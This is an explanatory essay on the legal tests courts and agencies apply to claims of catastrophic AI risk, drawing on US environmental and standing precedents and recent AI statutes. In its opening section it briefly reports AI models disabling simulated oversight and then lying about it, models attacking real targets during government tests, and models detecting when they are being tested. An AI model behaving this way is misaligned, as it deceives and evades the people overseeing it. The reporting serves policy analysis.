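# How Courts and Agencies Can Assess Claims of Low-Probability Catastrophic AI Harm

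## Catastrophic AI claims and the legal terms needed to judge them

Catastrophic AI harm is harm on the scale of mass death, very large economic loss or worse that an AI system causes or helps a person cause. No such harm has happened yet, but courts and regulators face requests to act on the possibility. A legislature may order an agency to police dangerous models, a developer may challenge the agency's rule, or campaigners may go directly to court, as nonprofits did when they sued several AI developers in San Francisco in November 2026. Courts and regulators must work with a probability that experts dispute and that nobody can calculate from past disasters.

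Judges and agencies heard claims of low-probability catastrophe before AI, from opponents of nuclear reactors, supertanker ports and particle colliders. Most of the law that people can use to argue or assess AI claims comes from those disputes, which were chiefly American.

### Misuse and loss of control

People who warn of AI catastrophe mostly mean frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and they make two different claims about it. The first is that someone could misuse a model to carry out a large-scale biological or cyber attack that would otherwise have been beyond them. The second is that humans could lose control of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The report is about the closest thing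 the field has to an official reference. It grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international bodies.

Making a biological weapon takes a pathogen, equipment and considerable practical laboratory knowledge, and the claim is mainly that a model might supply the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which o3, a 2025 model from OpenAI, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology lab protocols. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. The test does not show whether good advice would enable a novice to build a working weapon. Early "uplift studies", which compare people working with and without AI help, found little or no effect. A later one found substantial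 help, but on harmless stand-in tasks, because treaties and security laws make it risky to test the real thing. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that models had become better at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

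The evidence is firmer for cyberattacks because attackers already use AI tools. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model later found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. The catastrophic claim extrapolates from results like these to power grids or payment systems failing together. The results do not by themselves establish that claim, partly because defenders can use the same model to find and patch flaws first.

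According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires three things at once: a system able to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that lets it do so, such as one with access to cloud computing or permission to run code. Some of this behaviour has appeared in laboratory tests, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Their February report concluded that the systems of the time could not cause loss of control, but its evidence stops before December 2025. By August 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organisations during UK government tests. Such attacks fall well short of a permanent loss of control, but they make the February report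 a poor authority on what current systems will do.

The two types of claim also raise different legal problems. In a misuse claim, a third person's crime comes between the developer and the harm, and the developer will cite that crime in its defense. A loss-of-control claim involves no such person, but the claimant has to show that the machine has a tendency its makers did not intend and may not be able to detect.

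### Why informed people disagree

Some experts find it plausible that humans will lose control of AI systems and go extinct as a result. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the danger in time. Much of this disagreement is about how capable the systems will become, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them, so two experts can disagree even if they agree on every test result to date.

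Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from poor measurement. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use, so a model that passes a safety test may still behave badly outside it. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share. The panel found that AI is steadily lowering the expertise needed to make and use bioengineered agents, but in the same passage it called the actual extent of the risk "poorly understood".

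Courts and agencies need to treat these sources of disagreement differently. They can often order a company to hand over its test results, but no one can yet test the AI systems of 2030, so for claims about those systems they have to judge the quality of a forecast.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, chaired the international report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites that report repeatedly. Agreement between these two official assessments is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones would be, though it still has some value.

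### Who decides

Trial courts, agencies and reviewing courts assess these claims differently. A trial court hears a dispute between particular parties, finds the facts from the evidence they bring, and can order a party to pay, act or stop. An agency has its own technical staff and gathers its own information. If a statute gives it the power, it can write a rule for a whole industry or refuse a licence without an injured claimant. A court reviewing an agency usually relies on the record the agency compiled rather than finding facts itself, and decides whether the agency kept within its statute and reasonably explained its action.

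So the same evidence can properly lead to different results. An agency might restrict a model on evidence that would not be enough to win a trial, and a reviewing court might uphold the restriction without believing that the agency had the stronger scientific argument.

### The vocabulary of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence fails to settle a question. It normally falls on whoever asks for the order. A legislature can shift it, for instance by requiring a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Evidence is thin for most catastrophic AI claims, so who bears the burden may decide the case.

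The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be of a fact. In most American civil cases, the fact must be more likely than not, which lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Some civil questions require "clear and convincing" evidence, and criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An agency writing a general rule has to support its conclusion from the record and explain it, but usually doesn't have to meet a fixed standard of proof.

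Admissibility concerns whether a court may consider a piece of evidence at all, and weight is how much the evidence should count once admitted. For example, a judge might well admit an expert's testimony about the virology test if the researchers ran it competently and it bears on the dispute. How far skill at troubleshooting protocols carries over to building a weapon is a question of weight, and the opponent can question the expert about this in cross-examination. In a jury trial, the judge rules on admissibility and the jury decides weight; without a jury, the judge does both. The admissibility of testimony on AI risk has already come up in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. Agencies generally do not apply the courtroom rules of evidence, so they admit nearly all evidence and the parties argue about its weight.

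### Proof of a small risk

The risk threshold is how large a risk must be before a law applies or permits action. Most of the trouble in this area comes from confusing it with the standard of proof, which is how confident the decision-maker must be.

Suppose that an agency may restrict any model with at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years, and that the standard of proof is "more likely than not". The agency must then find it more likely than not that the chance is at least 1%, not that a catastrophe will happen. Anna alleges a 1% risk, and her test results and incident reports leave the agency 80% sure that she is right. She wins, even though by her own estimate there is a 99% chance that no catastrophe will happen. Ben alleges a 30% risk based on a thinly argued forecast. The agency is 20% sure that the forecast is sound and sees no other reason to believe in any risk,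 so Ben loses, even though the risk he alleges is thirty times as large. If the threshold were 5%, Anna would also lose on the same evidence, however sure the agency was of her claim, because a 1% risk would be too small.

A statistician will object that this discards information, and the arithmetic supports the objection. If the risk is zero whenever the claimant is wrong, averaging over the agency's doubts gives 0.8% for Anna (80% of 1%) and 6% for Ben (20% of 30%), so Ben's claim, which failed, carries the larger expected risk. The defence of the legal method is mostly practical. It makes a claimant commit to a definite statement that the other side can attack, whereas averaging gives some weight to every speculative claim, and a claim of large enough harm would still matter however little weight it received. An agency with discretion to balance costs and benefits may be able to use the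 average, in which case Ben's forecast might carry some weight.

A "1% chance" that a pump will fail can refer to a failure rate that engineers have counted. An AI catastrophe has no such history, so a "1% chance" of one can only mean the probability that the best available evidence supports. Proving that claim means showing that the evidence supports 1%, or at least a figure above the threshold.

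### Two reflexive errors

A judge who dismisses such a claim because the catastrophe is improbable or has never happened is applying the standard of proof to the catastrophe itself rather than to the risk of it. Hardly any precaution against rare disasters could be justified under that test. Regulators require containment buildings around reactors without believing that a meltdown is more likely than not. The lack of a precedent is relevant, but it is weak evidence when the models in question are a few months old and differ from earlier ones in exactly the abilities at issue.

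If a decision-maker dismisses a sound claim, no later judgment can repair the resulting harm. Damages do not help people who have died, and loss of control is by definition very hard or impossible to reverse. The decision-maker also cannot count on a clearer case arriving in time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it.

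The opposite error is to accept the claim because the stakes are enormous, treating severity as a substitute for evidence. If the predicted death toll is high enough, any probability above zero seems to justify any order, so a claimant gains more by describing a worse disaster than by proving a likelier one. A developer can use the same reasoning to oppose the order, answering that stopping its model would forfeit the defence against the next pandemic or leave the field to a less careful rival. Because both sides can point to enormous stakes, this reasoning can't settle whether to issue the order.

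This error also has victims, though they are harder to see. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after it began using advanced models to find them. An order that kept everyone from using those models would have left many of the bugs for attackers to find. Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. A court that restrains a company on an unproved allegation also wrongs that company, whatever the allegation.

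The severity of a possible harm is a reason for a legislature to set a low risk threshold, and for a judge to favor a temporary order while the evidence comes in, because a mistaken restriction is usually easier to undo than a catastrophe. But severity does not make a disputed fact more likely to be true.

### The order of the work

An adjudicator can avoid both errors by answering the questions in order. A US federal court must formally settle its power to hear a case before it rules on the merits, but the judge first has to know which law the claimant relies on.

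1. Find the risk threshold in that law. Until then nobody can tell whether a 1% risk would matter if the claimant proved it.
2. Decide whether this body can take up the claim. A federal court asks about standing: whether the claimant faces an injury, actual or sufficiently threatened, that the court can remedy. An agency asks what its statute empowers it to regulate and which dangers it has to study.
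3. Rule on what evidence comes in, expert opinion above all, and obtain what is missing from the companies that hold it or from neutral experts.
4. Judge what the evidence proves. This covers past incidents, forecasts and probability estimates, and also any argument from the developer that its system is safe.
5. Weigh the risk that the evidence supports against the severity of the harm and the cost of preventing it, as far as the law allows such weighing.
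6. Choose an order that fits the risk proved and that the decision-maker can revise as the evidence changes.

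## Finding how much risk the law requires

Statutes on dangerous technology rarely give their risk threshold as a number. They use terms such as "endanger", "significant risk", "foreseeable and material risk" or "imminent" risk, and leave agencies and judges to decide how likely the harm has to be. The same evidence may meet one of these standards and fail another, so the first step is to find the phrase in the governing text and see how earlier courts interpreted it. Much of the American law on the subject comes from two disputes, one over leaded gasoline and the other over benzene in factories.

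### "Endanger" and leaded gasoline

In the early 1970s most American gasoline contained lead, which refiners added to stop engines knocking. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to cut lead in stages, to an average of no more than 0.5 grams per gallon by 1979. The additive maker Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and others challenged the order.

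EPA relied on a chain of inferences because it could not isolate a group of people harmed by exhaust lead alone. Lead is a poison, and the agency considered a blood level of 40 micrograms per 100 grams a sign of danger to health. Surveys had found many city children above that level. Cars emitted most of the lead in the air, and EPA suspected that children also swallowed it in street dust. People also took in lead from food, water and old paint, so EPA treated exhaust lead as an avoidable addition to a total that was already too high for some of them.

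In January 1975 a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the rule. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) summarises the ruling as requiring EPA to show that exhaust added a measurable amount of lead to the human body, and that this amount caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population. The full court then reheard the case and in March 1976 upheld the rule by five votes to four. It had the same evidence as the panel but read "endanger" differently.

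In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), Judge J. Skelly Wright held for the D.C. Circuit majority that a danger is a threat of harm, so EPA did not have to prove that harm had occurred. Under his reading, danger has no fixed probability and is "composed of reciprocal elements of risk and harm, or probability and severity". Either a small chance of a great harm or a large chance of a lesser one can therefore endanger the public. Wright drew partly on *Reserve Mining*, a contemporary case about asbestos-like fibres in Lake Superior. He also allowed EPA to reason from suspected relationships, trends and imperfect data, but not from "hunches or wild guesses".

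Wright limited the principle in a footnote. He cited with approval an earlier panel's decision that let regulators give only minimal consideration to the worst kind of reactor accident because its probability was so low. So under *Ethyl*, greater severity lowers the probability that a claimant has to show, but never to zero. The minimum depends on the facts of each case, which gives little guidance to anyone planning a lawsuit.

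*Ethyl* is probably the best precedent for someone who wants to regulate AI on incomplete evidence, but it has limits. Everyone agreed that lead is toxic, and the argument was about how much harm it did at low doses. A claim about AI-assisted bioweapons is similar, since nobody doubts that pathogens kill and the dispute is over how much the model adds to the danger. The precedent fits a loss-of-control claim less well, because there the mechanism itself is in dispute. The court was also reviewing an expert agency's judgment and asked only whether it was rational, so the case is less useful to a judge who has to find the facts personally. And since 2024 the Supreme Court has told judges not to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so an agency in EPA's position today would have to persuade the court on what "endanger" means before getting any latitude on the science.

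### "Significant risk" and benzene

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on workers' exposure to benzene, an industrial solvent that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in air to 1. Most of its evidence of leukaemia came from exposures well above 10 parts per million, and it did not estimate how many workers would fall ill at 10. Instead, it relied on a general policy of treating no exposure to a carcinogen as safe without proof and setting the limit at the lowest level industry could feasibly reach. OSHA estimated that compliance would require about $266 million in capital investment and would lower exposure for about 35,000 workers.

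The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), which lawyers call the Benzene case. Five justices voted for that result but could not agree on a reason. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality of four. The statute covered rules "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment", and Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of all risk. He concluded that before OSHA could tighten a limit, it had to find that the existing one left workers facing a significant risk.

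Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapour. The second risk is a million times the first, and the plurality did not say where between them a risk becomes significant. Later regulators have still relied on the one-in-a-thousand figure because it was the only example the plurality gave of a risk that might be significant.

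The plurality put the burden on OSHA to show that it was at least more likely than not that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million presented a significant risk of material harm to health. As with Anna and Ben, the standard of proof applied to the size of the risk, so nobody had to show that any given worker would probably get leukaemia. Stevens also said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them. OSHA lost because it had made no finding that the risk was significant.

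The other justices were divided. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA had not met its burden. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, he would also have required a reasonable relation between the rule's costs and its benefits. Justice William Rehnquist thought that Congress had left the agency a choice that Congress should have made itself.

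Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting for four justices, argued that the plurality had invented the threshold, since Congress had told OSHA to protect workers from toxic substances as far as feasible and had not required it to measure the risk first. When science cannot yet measure a risk, requiring a measurement makes workers bear the consequences of the uncertainty. That objection is strong for AI, where measurement is poor and the companies hold much of the data. But OSHA did eventually meet the test, producing risk estimates and adopting the limit of 1 part per million in 1987. Workers spent the intervening seven years under the old limit, however, and a seven-year delay in AI would cover several generations of models.

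An agency that banned a model because nobody had proved it safe would repeat OSHA's mistake, unless its statute required the developer to prove safety. An agency would have a fair chance of being upheld under either case if it estimated the risk, even within a wide range, and explained its assumptions.

### What the AI statutes cover

California passed the first American law aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Under the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

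- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition's threshold of fifty people is far below human extinction, so a claimant can leave extinction out of the case and argue about one bad attack on a payments network, which is much easier to support. The words "materially contribute" also help the claimant, because they cover a developer whose model made a real difference to someone else's crime.

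The definition has few consequences, though. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law gives no official the power to stop a model. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before.

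New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that it covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Read literally, that phrase requires the catastrophe itself to be more likely than not. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban on release and follows California's definition, including the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds.

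Illinois's SB 315 is a similar disclosure law. It mainly adds a requirement for independent audits, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. Anyone applying it should still use the Illinois definition, which may not match California's word for word.

The EU took another route. Its AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. There is no death toll and no sum of money. A claimant therefore has more room to argue that a risk qualifies, and a developer has more room to argue that it doesn't. (US environmental law uses "reasonably foreseeable" as well, for a different purpose: it limits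 what an agency has to study.)

The AI Act is stricter than the American statutes. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It therefore currently has clearer authority than officials in California or New York to take a frontier model off the market because of its general dangerousness.

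### Proposals to let the US government stop a model

Two draft US federal laws would create a stopping power, and both depend on the word "imminent". Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Anthropic circulated the other draft privately in Congress until Politico published it in October. Neither is law. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the FRONTIER Act had gone to committee and that a separate Senate bill was in preparation in September.

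Both drafts use roughly California's figures. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats the "foreseeable and material risk" to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property, but it adds cyber weapons to the list and replaces "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available". It also excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form. A claimant would thus have to show what the model adds beyond a library and a search engine, and uplift studies would become central evidence. The Anthropic draft covers bioweapons, cyberattacks and models escaping their developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

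The bigger differences are in who decides and on what proof.

| | Anthropic draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Risk required | Foreseeable and imminent | "Imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a "present or impending" one |
| Who must prove it | Commerce, to the court | The Secretary, at a hearing inside the department |
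| How much proof | Enough to persuade a judge who decides every question "without deference" | "Adequate evidence" |
| What a court does afterwards | Appeals only | Overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without notice if the danger left no time for it. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, but no court could intervene before a final order, except on constitutional claims. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The bill uses the phrase "adequate evidence", but its definitions do not cover it. In federal contracting rules, which let officials suspend suspect contractors on "adequate evidence", the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, a lower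 standard than more likely than not. If courts borrowed that meaning, the Secretary could act on evidence too weak to win an ordinary civil trial.

The Anthropic draft puts Commerce in roughly the position of a plaintiff. The judge would not have to defer to the department's expertise or to the independent evaluator's report. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that this makes a dangerous model very hard to block. He also reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, that the draft directs the court to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. Calvin is right that the drafting is lopsided, though a judge who had just decided whether a catastrophe was imminent would be unlikely to overlook it. Calvin's objection that the draft would also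 stop state courts from suspending models on these grounds may be more damaging, because blocking a model could then become harder than it is now.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that halting a model is a substantial power and that courts should guard against its abuse by applying "a meaningful standard". He compared the procedure to emergency orders over workplace and chemical hazards, and conceded that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the casualty figures came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects the comparison. He argues that officials can weigh ordinary workplace dangers against benefits, but some AI mistakes may be permanent, so the government should take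 the model down first and argue about it later.

Cimino's analogy supports a more useful test than either of them drew from it. Under the workplace safety statute, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it. The test depends on whether there is time to use the normal process. It suits AI fairly well, because the normal process is slow and a released model can spread quickly. But neither draft's threshold takes that form, according to the bill text and the press reports.

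Critics give too little credit to the worry about abuse. A Secretary who can suspend a company's main product for 45 days, with almost no court able to interfere, could use that power to threaten a company that has annoyed the administration. Still, requiring the harm to be "imminent" is an odd way to prevent such abuse. In June 2026, Anthropic itself proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that government should be able to block models posing "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". Under that wording, independent review of the evidence would also protect the company, and the government would not have to wait until disaster was close.

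In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training (Amodei, 2026). The proposal is an outline of principles, so the blocking power has no statutory wording yet for a court to interpret. Amodei also suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Because the wait would apply to every such model, no official would have to prove that a particular one is dangerous, but it would also delay safe models.

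### One risk under three wordings

Suppose a released model carries a 0.5% chance each year of enabling a biological attack that kills 10,000 people. The decision-maker is 80% sure that this estimate is sound, which satisfies the more-likely-than-not standard. The decision-maker must still determine whether a 0.5% annual chance is enough risk under the law.

**"Significant risk", as in the Benzene case.** The claimant will say that a one-in-200 chance of an attack in a single year is already five times Stevens's one-in-a-thousand figure. The developer will answer that Stevens was talking about the risk to an individual. A 0.5% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people means 50 expected deaths a year. Spread over about 340 million Americans, that is a yearly risk of about one in 7 million for each person, or roughly one in 150,000 over a 45-year working life. By the developer's calculation,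 the attack would have to kill about 1.5 million people before the individual risk over a working life reached one in a thousand.

Both calculations are correct. The developer's calculation suits a workplace law, which protects each worker from a hazard of the job. A law against catastrophe addresses the event as a whole, and it would be strange to treat a massacre as less serious because it happened in a large country. The claimant should probably win this dispute, but the Benzene opinion does not settle it.

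The standard in SB 53 is a **"foreseeable and material risk"**. The attack is foreseeable because the evidence describes it, and 10,000 deaths is far above the statute's threshold of 50. Whether the risk is "material" is harder to decide. A court could borrow the test from securities law, where a company deciding whether to tell investors about an uncertain event must consider its probability together with its magnitude. Under that test, a one-in-200 yearly chance of mass murder would very likely be material. The claimant would then win and the developer would have to address the risk in its published documents, but the model would stay on the market.

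The two federal drafts use the word **"imminent"**. If that means the attack itself must be close, the government falls far short of the standard. A risk of 0.5% a year takes 200 years on average to produce an attack, and the chance of one during a 45-day provisional order is about one in 1,600. Under the Anthropic draft, a judge deciding without deference could easily read the word that way.

The FRONTIER Act's definition instead requires the *risk* to be "present or impending". A model that is already available poses a 0.5% risk today, so the Secretary wins on that reading. The developer's best reply is that every risk from a released model is present, so this reading makes "imminent" almost redundant, and courts dislike interpretations that make a word redundant. The workplace test would give a third result. If ordinary rulemaking took two years, the chance of an attack before it finished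 would be about 1%, and the judge would have to decide whether one could "reasonably expect" 10,000 deaths given a one-in-a-hundred chance of them.

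## Whether a court can hear a claim about future harm

Even when a risk is large enough to satisfy a statute, a claimant needs standing to sue over it in federal court. The Supreme Court derives this rule from Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The claimant must show that the injury is concrete, personal and either actual or imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a ruling could remedy it. Someone who fears a catastrophe has usually not been harmed yet, so most of the argument is about how likely the harm must be and how soon it must be expected.

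The standing rule favours developers. A company ordered to withdraw a model loses revenue at once, so it can nearly always challenge the order, but a person whom the model might kill has to prove standing before a federal judge will consider whether the government should have acted.

### "Certainly impending" harm

The strictest test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without showing probable cause. They expected the government to intercept their own calls to contacts overseas. The Court held, by five votes to four, that they lacked standing because a threatened injury had to be "certainly impending", and an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of interception was not enough.

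Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, divided the harm the plaintiffs feared into five steps. The government would have to target their contacts, use this law rather than its other surveillance powers, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and capture the plaintiffs' own conversations among them. Each step was plausible, but even steps that are individually likely can be unlikely to all happen. If each of five steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 33%.

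A misuse claim against an AI developer depends on a similar chain of events. A stranger must decide to attack, choose this model over a rival's, get past its safeguards, carry out the attack and hurt the plaintiff. The choice of model is a particular problem for the plaintiff. Alito treated the government's other surveillance methods as a separate reason to dismiss, because even plaintiffs who were certain to be overheard could not trace the surveillance to the law they were challenging. A developer can similarly argue that the attacker could have used a model that anyone can download. The majority was also reluctant to guess at the decisions of "independent actors", but that is less of an obstacle to a loss-of-control claim.

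The plaintiffs also argued that they were already spending money to avoid surveillance, for instance by travelling to talk in person. Alito replied that people cannot "manufacture standing" by spending money against a harm that is not certainly impending. He also rejected a suggestion that the government tell the judge privately whether it was listening, partly because it was the plaintiffs' job to prove standing. A court may give the same reason to someone suing over AI risk whose best evidence is in a developer's files.

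In a footnote to *Clapper*, Alito accepted that the Court had sometimes found a "substantial risk" of harm sufficient for standing. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the Court said a plaintiff could show either a substantial risk of harm or harm that is "certainly impending." Alito also wrote in *Clapper* that the Court is "especially rigorous" about standing when a plaintiff asks it to declare an act of Congress or the president unconstitutional, and that it had often found no standing in challenges to intelligence gathering. A suit against a private AI company raises neither concern.

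### A remote risk and a very small one

The Court had been more willing to find standing six years before *Clapper*, in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Massachusetts and others sued EPA for declining to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Five justices held that the state had standing because rising seas were already taking its coastal land. Regulating American cars would slow the warming only slightly, but Justice Stevens wrote that the "risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real", and that regulation would reduce it to some extent.

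That sentence supports an AI claim less than it appears to. Stevens wrote it after finding, on evidence EPA did not contest, that Massachusetts had already lost land. He also gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" as a state, and Congress had expressly allowed challenges to this sort of EPA decision. The case mainly suggests that a state attorney general would make a better plaintiff than a campaign group.

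The D.C. Circuit granted a private group standing over a tiny risk in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that thins the ozone layer, letting through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A treaty banned it except for critical uses, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that EPA's rule allowed too many exceptions. The court first dismissed the case because it considered the yearly risk to NRDC's members trivial. It changed its decision after EPA's expert explained that lifetime risk was the more appropriate measure. The industry's expert estimated each person's lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000, and EPA's expert estimated it at 1 in 129,000.

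NRDC had nearly half a million members. Among 500,000 people, a lifetime risk of 1 in 200,000 implies 2.5 cancers, and a risk of 1 in 129,000 implies 3.9. The court therefore inferred that two to four members would develop cancer because of the rule, which was enough for it to hear the case. Using lifetime rather than yearly figures mattered a great deal, because a risk of 1 in 200,000 spread over 75 years is 1 in 15 million a year, or one case among the members every 30 years. The judges expressed no opinion on whether a numerical test was right at all. NRDC then lost on the merits, because the international decisions it relied on were not law that an American court could enforce.

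The arithmetic is less helpful to an AI claimant because skin cancer cases are largely independent of one another, whereas a mass attack kills many people together or nobody. With 2.5 cancer cases expected, the chance that at least one member falls ill is about 92%. In the earlier AI example, the model has a 0.5% yearly chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, and we can assume the victims are spread evenly among 340 million Americans.

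| | Methyl bromide rule | AI-enabled attack |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 129,000 over a lifetime | About 1 in 170,000 over 40 years |
| Expected victims among 500,000 members | 2.5 to 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Chance that any member is a victim | 92% to 98% | 18% |

A judge who counts expected victims would treat the two cases alike, but one who asks whether at least one member will probably be hurt would hear only the first. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning fits the second approach better. The claimant would answer that an 18% chance of about 15 members dying together is a "substantial risk" to the group, even if it is less likely than not.

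Later rulings made such claims harder to bring. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that a weak federal standard for tyre-pressure warnings would expose its members to more car accidents. The D.C. Circuit (2008) required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm taking that increase into account, and it dismissed the challenge. Sturkie and Logan (2011) analysed four of the court's increased-risk cases from this period and noted that Judge David Sentelle, who became chief judge a month after the tyre ruling, repeatedly criticised such claims.

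In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to assume that some of the Sierra Club's 700,000 members would visit the forests affected by a federal rule. It required named members with definite plans to visit. Mank (2010) expected the decision to have the most effect in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, because that court had been more liberal than the D.C. Circuit in cases about government procedure. *Summers* does not necessarily defeat a claim like NRDC's, because every NRDC member lived under the ozone layer and bore part of the risk, while most Sierra Club members might never go near the affected forests. A claim of catastrophic AI harm is closer to NRDC's in that respect.

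### A threat to everyone

A 1% chance of human extinction is a 1% chance of death for every plaintiff, which is 2,000 times the lower figure in NRDC's case. Because extinction would kill every member of an organization, a longer membership list does not raise the chance that at least one member will be harmed. But defendants reply that an injury shared by all of humanity is not personal to the plaintiff.

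Federal courts refuse to hear people whose only complaint is that the government is breaking the law, since every citizen has that complaint. This reply is wrong to extend that rule to death, which injures each person however many others die. In *United States v. SCRAP* (1973), the Supreme Court warned that turning away injured people because many others are injured would mean that "the most injurious and widespread Government actions could be questioned by nobody". In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, it held that the fact that climate risks are widely shared did not reduce the state's interest in the case. These cases favour the plaintiff on this point, but the plaintiff must still show that the threat is real, which the people who tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider failed to do.

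### The collider in the American courts

The European research organisation CERN built and runs the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in Hawaii to keep it from operating. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), they alleged that it might destroy the Earth in three ways. Its collisions might turn the planet into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter; create a small black hole into which the Earth would fall; or produce a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole, and set off a runaway reaction.

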